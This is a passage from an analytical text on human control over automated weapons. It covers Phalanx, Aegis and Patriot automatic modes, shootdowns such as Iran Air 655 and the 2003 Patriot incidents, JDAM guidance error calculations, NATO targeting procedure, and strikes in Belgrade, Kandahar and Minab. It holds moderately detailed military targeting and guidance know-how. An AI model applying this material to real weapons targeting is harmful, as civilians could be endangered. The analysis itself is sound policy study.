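| Aim | Gunner | Gunner aims the sight, motors the gun | Motors |
| Hold steady | Nobody, the tank stops | Stabilisers | Nobody, the vehicle stops |
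| Time the shot | Gunner | Gunner permits, circuit fires | Crew, with the computer timing a salvo |
| Assess | Commander and gunner | Commander and gunner | Observer |

### Why few people objected

Hardly anyone seems to have raised a moral objection to stabilisers. They carry out an aim that a person has already chosen, and trials can measure how far off they are. The circuit that delays the shot chooses when to fire, but only within the next few seconds and after the gunner has picked the target.

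A critic could have objected more indirectly that stabilisers let crews fire on the move, when they could see less. The Centurion's crew had trouble even judging distances. In 1944, American instructors taught gunners to fire the stabilised machine gun at suspicious bushes, hedges and haystacks as they drove, though anyone might have been behind them. The stabiliser made this more effective, but the instructors had chosen the practice, and a ban on stabilisers would not have made a gunner look more carefully before firing from a halt.

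### Software that points out targets

In early 2019 the US Army asked companies to help build the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS) for armoured vehicles. Its software would search sensor images for possible targets and help aim the gun at them. The army wanted crews to find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than by hand. The project drew objections, and news reports soon described it as an AI-powered killing machine. The army then added a statement that Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons still applied. Officials said the software would alert a soldier, who would judge whether the target was hostile and decide whether to fire.

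On that description, ATLAS leaves the decision with the soldier but, unlike a stabiliser, helps to find and identify the target. The difficulties Cameron describes are a good reason to want such help. But a soldier who sees a marked vehicle with the gun already pointing at it may treat the mark as an identification.

Suppose the software marks 95% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of civilian ones, which would be a good result in dust and smoke. If 100 of the 5,000 vehicles on a road are military, it marks 95 of them and 98 civilian vehicles. More than half of the marks are then wrong, and the soldier has to find out which. Faster searching could give the soldier more time to check, provided the crew doesn't use all the time saved to fire sooner.

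## Air defences that can fire on their own, 1980 to today

A soldier can often take a second look at a truck that a screen marks as a possible target, but a warship's crew may have no time to do the same with an incoming missile, because one that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is close. A radar 10 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 3 metres when it is about 20 km away. The missile then arrives in 67 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, or 20 seconds if it travels at 1,000.

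The crew can't spend all of that time thinking. If they want to destroy the missile with one of their own at a distance d from the ship, the time they have before they must launch is

(D − d)/v − d/u

where D is the distance at which they first see it, v is its speed and u is the average speed of their own missile. With d at 5 km and u at 900 metres per second, they have 44 seconds against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one. An officer who takes 10 seconds to judge each contact could deal with four slow missiles in turn, but would be too late for a single fast one.

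People still chose the targets for the radar-directed guns of 1944. From the late 1970s designers began to automate that choice too, starting with defence, where speed mattered most and targets were easiest to describe. Few things other than a missile fly low, fast and straight at a ship, and a missile has nobody on board. Hesitation can also be fatal, as it was in May 1987, when the American frigate Stark tracked an Iraqi jet for about an hour without firing. The crew did not use the ship's automatic gun, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that most weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were still defensive, and that forces intended them to act on their own only when people would be too slow.

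### How Phalanx picks a target

The gun on the Stark was a Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since 1980. It is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with two radars on the same mount, and it is the last defence against a missile that has got past everything else. In automatic mode, a setting in which a defensive system detects, selects and fires while a person can at most stop it, an engagement goes like this:

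1. The search radar sweeps the sky around the ship and picks up an object.
2. From successive echoes, the computer works out the object's distance, speed and heading.
3. It tests whether the speed lies between set limits, and whether the path leads to the ship or close by. An object 5 km away that is heading 3 degrees to one side will miss by about 260 m.
4. If the object passes the tests, the tracking radar takes over and measures its position more finely. Motors turn the gun towards the point where the shells should meet it.
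5. The gun opens fire when that point comes within range.
6. The radar follows the stream of shells as well as the target. The computer measures the angle between them and shifts the aim to close the gap.
7. The gun stops when the object breaks up or no longer threatens the ship, and the radar goes back to searching.

The sixth step automates the aim correction that earlier gunners made by watching splashes. The third replaces human identification with a target profile based on speed and direction. Phalanx does not send the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer, so a friendly aircraft diving at the ship could fit the profile. Objects other than aircraft could fit it too. In February 1991 the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to confuse an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the nearby frigate Jarrett fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the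 battleship.

A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last 1.5 km, roughly the effective range of the Phalanx gun, in five seconds. Someone at the console can stop the gun in that time but can hardly judge the target, so the main decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic mode. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes a British minister who told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise the release of weapons even with Phalanx. That could mean approving each burst or only switching the gun to automatic, which gives the human much less control.

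### The modes of Aegis and Patriot

Aegis, the system on many of the US Navy's larger warships, connects a long-range radar, computers and missiles. The radar can reportedly track more than a hundred objects at once. Officers can write rules in advance for what counts as a threat, such as an object that has a certain speed, height and direction and doesn't reply to the friend-or-foe query. Recent versions have four settings, and only the last, "auto-special", lets the ship launch missiles without further human action.

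Patriot is a land-based missile battery that two operators run from a control station. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on army air defences for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps, but a person has to authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, operators have very few chances to influence what the computer does next.

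| System and mode | What starts an attack | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | An object passes the speed and heading tests | Switch the mode on or off, stop the gun |
| Aegis, manual and two middle settings | A person acts before each launch | Choose the target, with varying help from the computer |
| Aegis, auto-special | An object matches the crew's rules | Write the rules, stop the launch |
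| Patriot, semi-automatic | An operator authorises it | Refuse, or check the track first |
| Patriot, automatic | The computer classifies an object as a threat and a launcher is ready | Halt the launch, hold launchers on standby, abort the missile in flight |

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's designers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works much lower, among airliners and its own side's jets. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode.

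That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles that came in too fast for operators to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. Officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional inquiry put the share below 9%. The army believed the officials' figures. According to Hawley, it then cut the training and experience of its crews, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

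### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system guided the missiles, but the captain chose the target.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Orders issued after the attack on the Stark had given American captains more freedom to fire first. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming straight at them at about 450 knots, or nearly 14 km a minute. The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47 and, according to Bode and Watts, the captain had decided to fire by 10:51. The missiles left the ship about three minutes later.

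Several pieces of evidence pointed the other way:

- The Aegis display showed the aircraft climbing. The crew told the captain that it was descending, as an attacker might, and the officer who should have checked did not look.
- Aircraft carry transponders, which answer radio queries with a code. Snopes, the fact-checking website, writes that the consoles showed only a type of reply that civilian and military aircraft both use, though the crew remembered a purely military one.
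- The airliner did not answer warnings, which the crew read as hostile. They had called four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civilian one, but never on the air traffic control frequencies that its pilots were most likely to be listening to.

The mistake about height may have come from a change of track number. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Aegis automatically renumbered it 4131, to match the number that another American ship was using, and 4474 was reassigned to a US Navy attack aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have read the height of the attack aircraft, which was descending.

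The other ship, the frigate Sides, received the same radar data over a link. Her captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter, and her specialists recognised the civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. The Sides did not have Aegis, but her captain was also not in the middle of a gun battle, so comparing the two ships can't separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of the fight.

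The official inquiry was the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). According to Bode and Watts's summary, it found that Aegis had worked as designed, since people were responsible for telling one type of aircraft from another, and that combat stress had probably contributed to the error. The inquiry declined to blame the captain and crew, and in his covering memorandum the Secretary of Defense ordered an administrative censure withdrawn. The Navy then spent seven years researching how people make decisions with such systems, and redesigned parts of the display.

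Bode and Watts object to calling this human error, because the term draws attention away from the equipment. They have a point about the track numbers, since a system that reuses a number without alerting its operators makes this mistake more likely. But the screen also showed that the aircraft was climbing, and nobody checked it. The captain made the decision himself, but this did not protect the passengers because the people around him had given him the wrong facts.

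### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, this time after the system itself produced false information.

The first was a British Tornado, in late March. Patriot classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar signals and so threatens the battery. The crew sent a friend-or-foe query and received no answer. They had about a minute to act. A 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision, and they launched.

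British investigators found several causes. The battery was operating alone, and the Tornado's own transponder may not have worked. The rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad for this war, because they covered models from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. Every target profile is a compromise, since widening it makes the system less likely to ignore a real missile that flies a little slower than expected, but more likely to mistake a jet for a missile.

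After the Tornado incident, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that there would be a second check before anything fired. On 2 April radio interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher fires when the battery is in automatic mode. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor hit.

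An army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, since the evidence against the track became clear only afterwards. He seems right at least about the order to ready the launchers, because commanders had been using the standby switch to prevent firing, and the officer understood "ready" differently from how the computer was programmed to treat it.

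Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the invasion, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, and two of those (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The two rates differ so much because almost everything in the sky was friendly. Patriot batteries were also at risk from friendly aircraft. On 25 March, an American F-16 pilot whose jet warned him of a radar lock attacked the source, which was a Patriot battery.

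### A supervisor's job

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Bode and Watts quote its finding that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design. It criticised the friend-or-foe equipment, which had performed badly in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

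In 2004 the general in charge of the army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whose laboratory investigated the question, thinks no method reliably does this. People are bad at keeping watch when nothing happens for hours, and they learn to stop checking a machine that has been right all day. When something goes wrong, they have to work out what the machine has been doing before they can decide whether to stop it. Operators also lose the skill of running an engagement because they seldom do it by hand.

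Hawley found that more automation requires more training, contrary to a common expectation, because a supervisor has to understand both the work and how the machine does it. Patriot training before 2003 consisted largely of drills with a known right answer. He concludes that a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules, and he doubts that even good training makes human supervision reliable.

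Hawley's account calls for some caution because in it he was right and the army was wrong. But he wrote the first version of his warnings in 1992, before the accidents, and he reports that a specialist on the army's investigation told him it had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The Defense Science Board's finding about trust also supports him. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and two later cases to argue that the way forces buy and develop software contributes to military accidents. Hawley makes a similar complaint about weapons programmes that fix every requirement before anyone knows how crews will use the system.

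He does not want to abolish automatic modes. Operators who insisted on checking each track in a salvo of ballistic missiles would let some missiles through. He asks that crews learn from experience when the system fails and train on hard and ambiguous cases, and that developers take users' experience into account.

### Has minimal control become normal?

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 countries have used, ranging from short-range guns to defences against ballistic missiles. They recorded each system's upgrades and automated functions. As rough signs of how much a person could do, they also recorded the time from detection to firing in automatic mode and the number of targets the system can handle at once. Several short-range systems take about six seconds to fire. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten, and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

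They then studied four sets of failures: the Vincennes shootdown, the Patriot shootdowns and the loss of two airliners. A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Both missile crews probably lacked a full picture of civilian traffic. The Iranian operator had been told to expect cruise missiles, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide.

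They argue from this that each upgrade took over a little more of the operator's work, until the job that remained was both minimal and impossibly hard. Because armed forces kept using the systems and critics noticed only the accidents, a weak form of supervision came to seem appropriate without anyone having to defend it. Diplomats may now negotiate a standard of meaningful human control when military practice has already set a lower one. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* makes the same argument, and contrasts the norms that governments debate with those that grow out of unspoken habit.

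Since 1987, American law has forbidden missile defences to use lethal force without an "affirmative human decision", but it has never defined the phrase. Hawley says the requirement had little effect on how anyone built or ran these systems, and that officials treated it as met if somebody was sitting at the console.

The accidents themselves are weaker support. The captain of the Vincennes gave the order to fire, and the British report says that the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. Bode and Watts think the Iranian crew was probably operating in manual mode, because the computer would not have classed an airliner as a cruise missile, and nobody has established which mode the Buk was in. Only the F/A-18 was clearly lost to an automatic launch. The other cases show that people decide badly when they are hurried and poorly informed. That matters for human control, but it is not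 the same as a machine taking over. Bode and Watts also chose cases that had gone wrong, and much of their catalogue, whose entries they present as indicative, relies on manufacturers' publicity.

Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that systems such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to stay under meaningful human control. Its reasons were that they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, aim at munitions rather than people, and let a person override them.

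This argument is mostly convincing for Phalanx on the open sea. The gun covers a very small area, little besides a real threat matches its target profile, and the crew know whether friendly aircraft are near. The override is the weakest of the three points because it leaves so little time to decide. If a system fires six seconds after detection and a person needs two seconds to notice and react, four seconds are left for judgement.

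The reply fits Patriot much less well. Patriot defends a large area that friendly aircraft cross, and it has to recognise missiles that fly rather like jets. Short-range guns now have a similar problem with small drones, which are slow and much less distinctive than missiles. If a crew lowers the minimum target speed to include drones, more harmless objects will also meet the criteria.

It is harder to say whether all this amounts to a norm. Governments that make an exception for defensive systems in their policies on autonomous weapons don't seem to regard those systems as the standard for everything else. But the exception depends on human supervision, and Bode and Watts have good evidence that this supervision is often weaker than it sounds.

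### Changes in use

After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units needed its permission for each engagement, and getting it often takes too long against a ballistic missile. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied. The army also taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much and kept moving people to other jobs before they became expert. In tests that departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003.

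Some upgrades have given operators better information. Thales, which makes the French Crotale system, says a newer infrared camera lets operators see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Other upgrades increase speed, such as new software that helps the Dutch Goalkeeper gun detect targets and switch between them faster.

Armed forces seldom publish which mode their crews use, so recent evidence comes mainly from combat. In January 2024 a missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen came within about a mile of the American destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. That December the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg, which had been defending against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea, shot down one US Navy F/A-18 and fired at another, both from the carrier it was there to protect. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The Navy's inquiry,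 published a year later, found that the crew had mistaken the jets for incoming missiles. It faulted the captain's decision to fire and the cruiser's lack of training with the rest of the carrier's group.

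## GPS-guided bombs and what people still decide, 1991 to today

Air-defence crews may have seconds to judge a target, but the staff who plan an air attack often have days. With GPS-guided bombs, these planners can make nearly all of their judgements before the aircraft takes off, and the pilot doesn't have to see the target.

Bad weather had limited guided bombs in the Gulf War, so in 1992 American engineers began work on one that would hit in any weather, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38*. They developed the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail section that ground crews bolt onto an ordinary bomb of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 pounds. B-2 bombers first dropped it in combat in 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. A tail kit cost about $22,000 in 2007 dollars, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report*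 (2019) listed a planned total of 470,656 kits.

### From coordinates to impact

A JDAM attack has six steps:

1. Someone enters the target's latitude, longitude and height. Ground staff can do this before take-off, the crew can type in new coordinates during the flight, or a sensor on the aircraft can measure them.
2. The aircraft passes its own position and velocity to the bomb. The bomb's inertial instruments measure only changes in motion, so they need a starting point.
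3. The crew fly into the "launch acceptability region", the volume of air from which the bomb can reach the target. The pilot presses the release switch.
4. As the bomb falls, its GPS receiver picks up satellite signals and calculates the bomb's position.
5. Between GPS readings, and whenever the signal drops out, inertial navigation keeps the position up to date.
6. A computer compares the bomb's path with one that leads to the coordinates and moves the tail fins to close the gap. It repeats this until impact.

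The third step caused trouble in development. DOT&E's *Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM)*, a 1998 report by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, notes that the planning software, the cockpit display and the bomb's real capability did not match. A pilot could therefore have been inside the region shown on the screen but outside the real one. Engineers had to make the three match before the main trials.

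The Air Force writes that the bomb "autonomously navigates" to its target coordinates, but only the steering is autonomous, because a person has chosen the place. Like a laser-guided bomb, it corrects its course in a closed loop, but it measures its error against stored coordinates instead of a spot of light that somebody can move. If the coordinates are wrong, the loop still works but steers the bomb to the wrong place.

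### Satellite timing and inertial drift

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time from about 20,000 km up. The receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) puts the distance out by 3 m, which is how far light travels in that time.

The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the bomb carries a much cheaper one. If that clock is wrong by b seconds, every distance it measures is wrong by the same amount, cb:

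measured distance = √((X − x)² + (Y − y)² + (Z − z)²) + cb

X, Y and Z give the satellite's position, and x, y and z the bomb's. The receiver has the first three and must calculate the bomb's position and b. It needs at least four satellites, because there are four unknowns and each satellite gives one equation. Without the fourth, a clock error of a thousandth of a second would shift every distance by 300 km. Solving for the clock error doesn't remove delays in the atmosphere, because they differ from one satellite to another, though signals from more satellites help.

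For inertial navigation, the bomb carries accelerometers, which measure how it speeds up, slows down or moves sideways, and gyroscopes, which keep track of which way the accelerometers are pointing. The computer adds up the accelerations to get a velocity, then adds up the velocities to get a position. This also adds up any error. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount a, the position error after t seconds is

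error = ½at²

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, makes the calculated position drift by half a metre in 10 seconds and by 18 m in 60. An error in the starting velocity has an effect that grows more slowly, in proportion to time. If the aircraft gives the bomb a starting velocity that is wrong by 0.1 m/s, the calculated position is wrong by 6 m after a minute.

GPS readings jump about but don't drift, while the inertial position is smooth but drifts, so the computer keeps using GPS to correct the inertial position. Losing the signal 10 seconds before impact adds little error, but losing it at release lets the drift build up all the way down.

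### How accurate the bomb is

The Defense Department required a CEP of 13 m with GPS and hoped for 5 m. The U.S. Air Force reports that more than 450 bombs dropped in the trials of 1998 and 1999 achieved an accuracy of 9.6 m, but doesn't say exactly how it measured this.

| Circular error probable (CEP) | With GPS | GPS lost after release |
|---|---|---|
| Original figure, 1998 | 13 m | Under 30 m |
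| Later goal | 5 m | Under 30 m |
| Measured, in the Defense Department's 2019 report | 4.2 m | No figure given |

The right-hand column is less certain than the left because its numbers are design figures. DOT&E still gave 30 m in its report for 2010 but 20 m in its report for 2012. The Air Force gives the 30 m figure only for flights of up to 100 seconds, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) adds that the aircraft must have had a good GPS position to pass to the bomb. An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² would alone cause 50 m of drift in 100 seconds, which exceeds the 30 m limit. The latest JDAMs have a receiver for the military's own GPS code because jamming can block the signal (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

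These figures describe how close the bomb comes to its coordinates. The coordinates have an error of their own, and if the two errors are independent, they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

total CEP = √(guidance CEP² + coordinate CEP²)

If guidance contributes 5 m of error and the coordinates 12 m, the total error is 13 m. Perfect guidance would reduce that by only 1 m, while halving the coordinate error would bring it below 8 m. Adding a laser seeker to the bomb avoids the coordinate error if someone can point a laser at the target.

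The 4.2 m figure applies to bombs that descend at more than 60 degrees to the ground. At shallower angles, an error in the target's height makes the bomb miss by more. If someone enters a target height 10 m too high, a bomb descending at 60 degrees lands about 6 m too far on, and one descending at 30 degrees lands about 17 m too far on.

### A night attack through cloud

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal researcher, studied how armed forces use such weapons by attending military courses and exercises and talking to more than 50 practitioners. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's law blog that gives her own views, she describes a routine mission in which an F-16 fighter carrying JDAMs takes off at night to attack a military compound. Cloud covers the area and it is raining heavily.

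Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points and a recommended number and type of bombs. The package also contains an estimate of the harm to civilians, which is low as long as the pilot follows the precautions in it. The pilot then goes through the six steps of the "kill chain":

1. Find. The pilot flies towards coordinates that are already in the computer, so finding the target is a matter of navigation.
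2. Fix. This is where a pilot would normally use the aircraft's sensors to identify the target. Here cloud and rain hide it, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and on the staff who approved the attack.
3. Track. A compound doesn't move, so there is nothing to follow.
4. Target. Legal questions and the risk to civilians belong to this step, but officers on the ground have already dealt with them. As the risk is low, the pilot may attack without asking for permission again.
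5. Engage. The computer indicates when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch, which aircrew call "pickling". The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates.
6. Assess. The pilot can often report only whether the bomb hit. Others may have to find out what damage it did.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful. The table compares this pilot's tasks with those of a crew using a laser-guided bomb.

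| Task | Aircraft with a laser-guided bomb, 1991 | F-16 with a JDAM above cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Staff beforehand, then the crew on a display | Staff beforehand |
| Decide to attack | Usually commanders, before take-off | Commanders, before take-off |
| Locate | Aircraft's computer | Staff who measure the coordinates |
| Aim | Crew, with the laser spot | Whoever enters the coordinates |
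| Time the release | Computer, with the pilot's consent | Computer, with the pilot's consent |
| Steer in flight | Seeker and fins | GPS, inertial navigation and fins |
| Assess | Cockpit video and photographs | Pilot's report, then other sources |

The last person to look at the F-16's target may have been an analyst studying a photograph several days earlier.

### Does the pilot control the bomb?

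Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, holds that pressing a fire button when a computer indicates is not enough for human control if the person lacks a clear awareness of what is happening. By that standard, the F-16 pilot does not have enough control, because the pilot releases the bomb on the computer's cue and would not know if a bus full of civilians had just stopped outside the compound.

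One can also argue that the pilot is in control, because the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb does, and drops it to produce that effect. Similarly, a surgeon who relies on a laboratory's test result still decides to operate. This argument holds only if the pilot has received enough information to know that the attack is lawful.

Both answers concern the same pilot, but they differ on how much a person may take on trust. The second seems acceptable for a well-checked target far from any civilians. But the pilot receives only a description and a set of coordinates, and cannot tell from these whether the target was well checked.

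Ekelhof does not choose between them because she thinks the question is too narrow: it concerns only the person who releases the weapon. Many people help decide what to attack, at different times, and some approve the target before anyone has chosen a weapon for it. She concludes that control is spread across the whole targeting process, among a range of people and sometimes machines. She thinks meaningful human control could still serve as the threshold for acceptable conduct, but only if applied to the whole organisation.

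Her example supports this conclusion well for planned attacks on fixed targets. She put together a typical mission mostly from interviews, since little has been written about what aircrew do, and she chose one in which the pilot has very little to judge. When a target appears at short notice, the pilot's part in keeping the attack lawful can be very different. Some pilots on such missions receive so little information that they do not know what type of target they are attacking.

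Distributed control also doesn't mean that every carefully planned attack is under control. Staff had chosen the compound, and the guidance only had to steer the F-16's bomb to it. The bomb could go astray, but its guidance had no way to select a different compound.

### How staff choose and approve a target

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the six phases of NATO's targeting process. The commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, staff match weapons to those targets, the commander decides, a unit plans and carries out the attack, and staff assess the result. In practice the phases overlap, and staff go back to earlier ones as they learn more. Before the process starts, the member governments approve broad categories of target, such as air defences or supply depots.

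Target development begins with the enemy's system as a whole. Analysts studying an air-defence network, for example, have to learn how its radars, command posts and power supplies depend on each other, which can take many months. They then propose individual targets. Other staff check that the intelligence is correct and that each target does what the analysts think it does. In a further check, staff assess whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law, and what would happen if nobody attacked it.

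Someone also has to measure the coordinates, usually a specialist working from satellite or aerial images. In two pictures taken from different angles, a roof shifts against the ground around it, and the size of the shift gives its height. One second of latitude is about 31 m, so rounding to the nearest second can move the aim point by 15 m. Reading 30 minutes 30 seconds as 30.30 minutes moves it by about 370 m. Maps can also use different reference systems, so a latitude and longitude taken from an old European map may refer to a spot more than 100 m from where a GPS receiver would put it.

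Once the aim point is known, staff choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage. They work out how far the blast and fragments would reach, look for homes, schools and hospitals within that distance, and judge how many people are likely to be there at the time. If the estimate is too high, they can try a smaller bomb, a different angle or an attack at night. Ekelhof stresses that the commander receives only an estimate. Its accuracy also depends on whether the target was correctly identified earlier. If a database lists a school as a barracks, staff won't count the people inside as civilians.

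Lawyers, intelligence staff and representatives of the different forces then discuss the target in working groups and on a board. The commander approves, rejects or suspends it, for example because the intelligence is insufficient. The unit that receives the target plans the attack in detail and has its own duty to take precautions.

An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that 85 to 90% of targeting is intelligence work. That is one person's estimate, but the steps above make it plausible. Those steps also take time, and commanders have often had too little of it. Ekelhof reports that NATO members learned in the Balkans in the late 1990s, and again in Libya in 2011, that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks.

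### Belgrade and Kandahar

On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 dropped five JDAMs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The guidance worked, but the planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 m away.

In July of that year George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress how this had happened. The CIA itself had proposed the target. One of its officers knew the agency's street address but not its coordinates, so he estimated them by comparing house numbers on neighbouring streets. Soldiers learn this kind of method to find a rough position on a map, but Tenet said nobody should use it to set an aim point. The officer's estimate led him to the embassy building, which his maps did not identify as the embassy, although it had moved there in 1996.

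Later checks failed for the same reason. Military databases of protected buildings still listed the embassy at its old address, so reviewers who consulted them saw nothing wrong. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues about it, but the attack went ahead. China never accepted the American account. Some newspapers reported that the attack had been deliberate, which American officials denied.

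An error of 300 m is 60 times the bomb's circular error probable (CEP) of 5 m, the radius within which half of such bombs are expected to land. A less accurate bomb might have missed, as it might have at the Amiriyah shelter.

On 5 December 2001, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, an American soldier was directing air attacks on Taliban fighters whose position he could see. A B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound JDAM on his own side, killing three American soldiers and some of their Afghan allies. The bomb also slightly injured Hamid Karzai, whom Afghan delegates in Germany had just chosen to lead the country.

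The following March, the Washington Post, citing a defence official, reported that the error had apparently followed a battery change. The soldier had used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the Taliban position, then changed its battery. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own position, and he passed that to the bomber as the target. As with the reused track number on the Vincennes, the display looked normal but now referred to something else.

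The aircrew could not see the mistake from the numbers alone, but they could have caught it by comparing the target's position with that of the soldiers who had called them. This check takes seconds if someone has recorded the soldiers' position.

In both Belgrade and Kandahar, a single person produced the wrong coordinates, and the people who came after him had nothing independent to compare them with. The planners in the Belgrade case had time to check but were far from the target, while the man who gave the coordinates in Kandahar was close enough to observe the enemy but had very little time. Neither time nor a nearby observer was enough by itself to prevent the error. Human errors like these are part of why Mary Cummings, an American engineer and former fighter pilot, would rather have weapons certified by testing than rely on human control.

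### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Like GPS-guided bombs, Tomahawks fly to a location that staff have chosen beforehand. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Just Security reports at least 165 dead, and The Intercept (2026) at least 175.

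The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. In March an official told The Intercept that a preliminary military inquiry had found a "targeting error". The military had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency and mistaken the school for part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

Officials involved in a fuller Pentagon inquiry gave Bloomberg more details in September. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises what they said and what commercial satellite images show. By about 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and images from the following year show bright paint and a football field. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. An earlier New York Times report said that targeting officials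 had relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. The dates don't quite fit, because images from about 2019 should have shown walls built by about 2017.

The officials also said there had been little checking. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 90 seconds. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also based on Bloomberg's report, staff had once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets but now did much of that work in minutes. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and nobody on those teams had reviewed the site.

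Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added functions that recheck the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies.

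The September accounts appear to rest on the same anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not published its report. But the claim that the data was outdated is well supported, because separate reports had already described the problem in March. Maven's part is less certain. The software did not create the old database entry, and whether it should have caught the mistake depends on what the military had set it up to do. Ekelhof had warned in 2018 that software which determines what staff see could influence the choice of targets at least as much as a weapon does. Minab suggests that people may also stop looking for a kind of mistake because they assume the software will find it.

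In Belgrade, the planners knew which agency they wanted to hit but not where it was. In Minab, the missiles hit a building that the planners had listed, but they were wrong about what it was. More accurate coordinates would not have helped. A recent photograph might have, because the school, unlike the shelter in Amiriyah, looked different from a military building from above. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That is hard to dispute if commercial satellite images already showed a football field.

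### Who answers for a mistake

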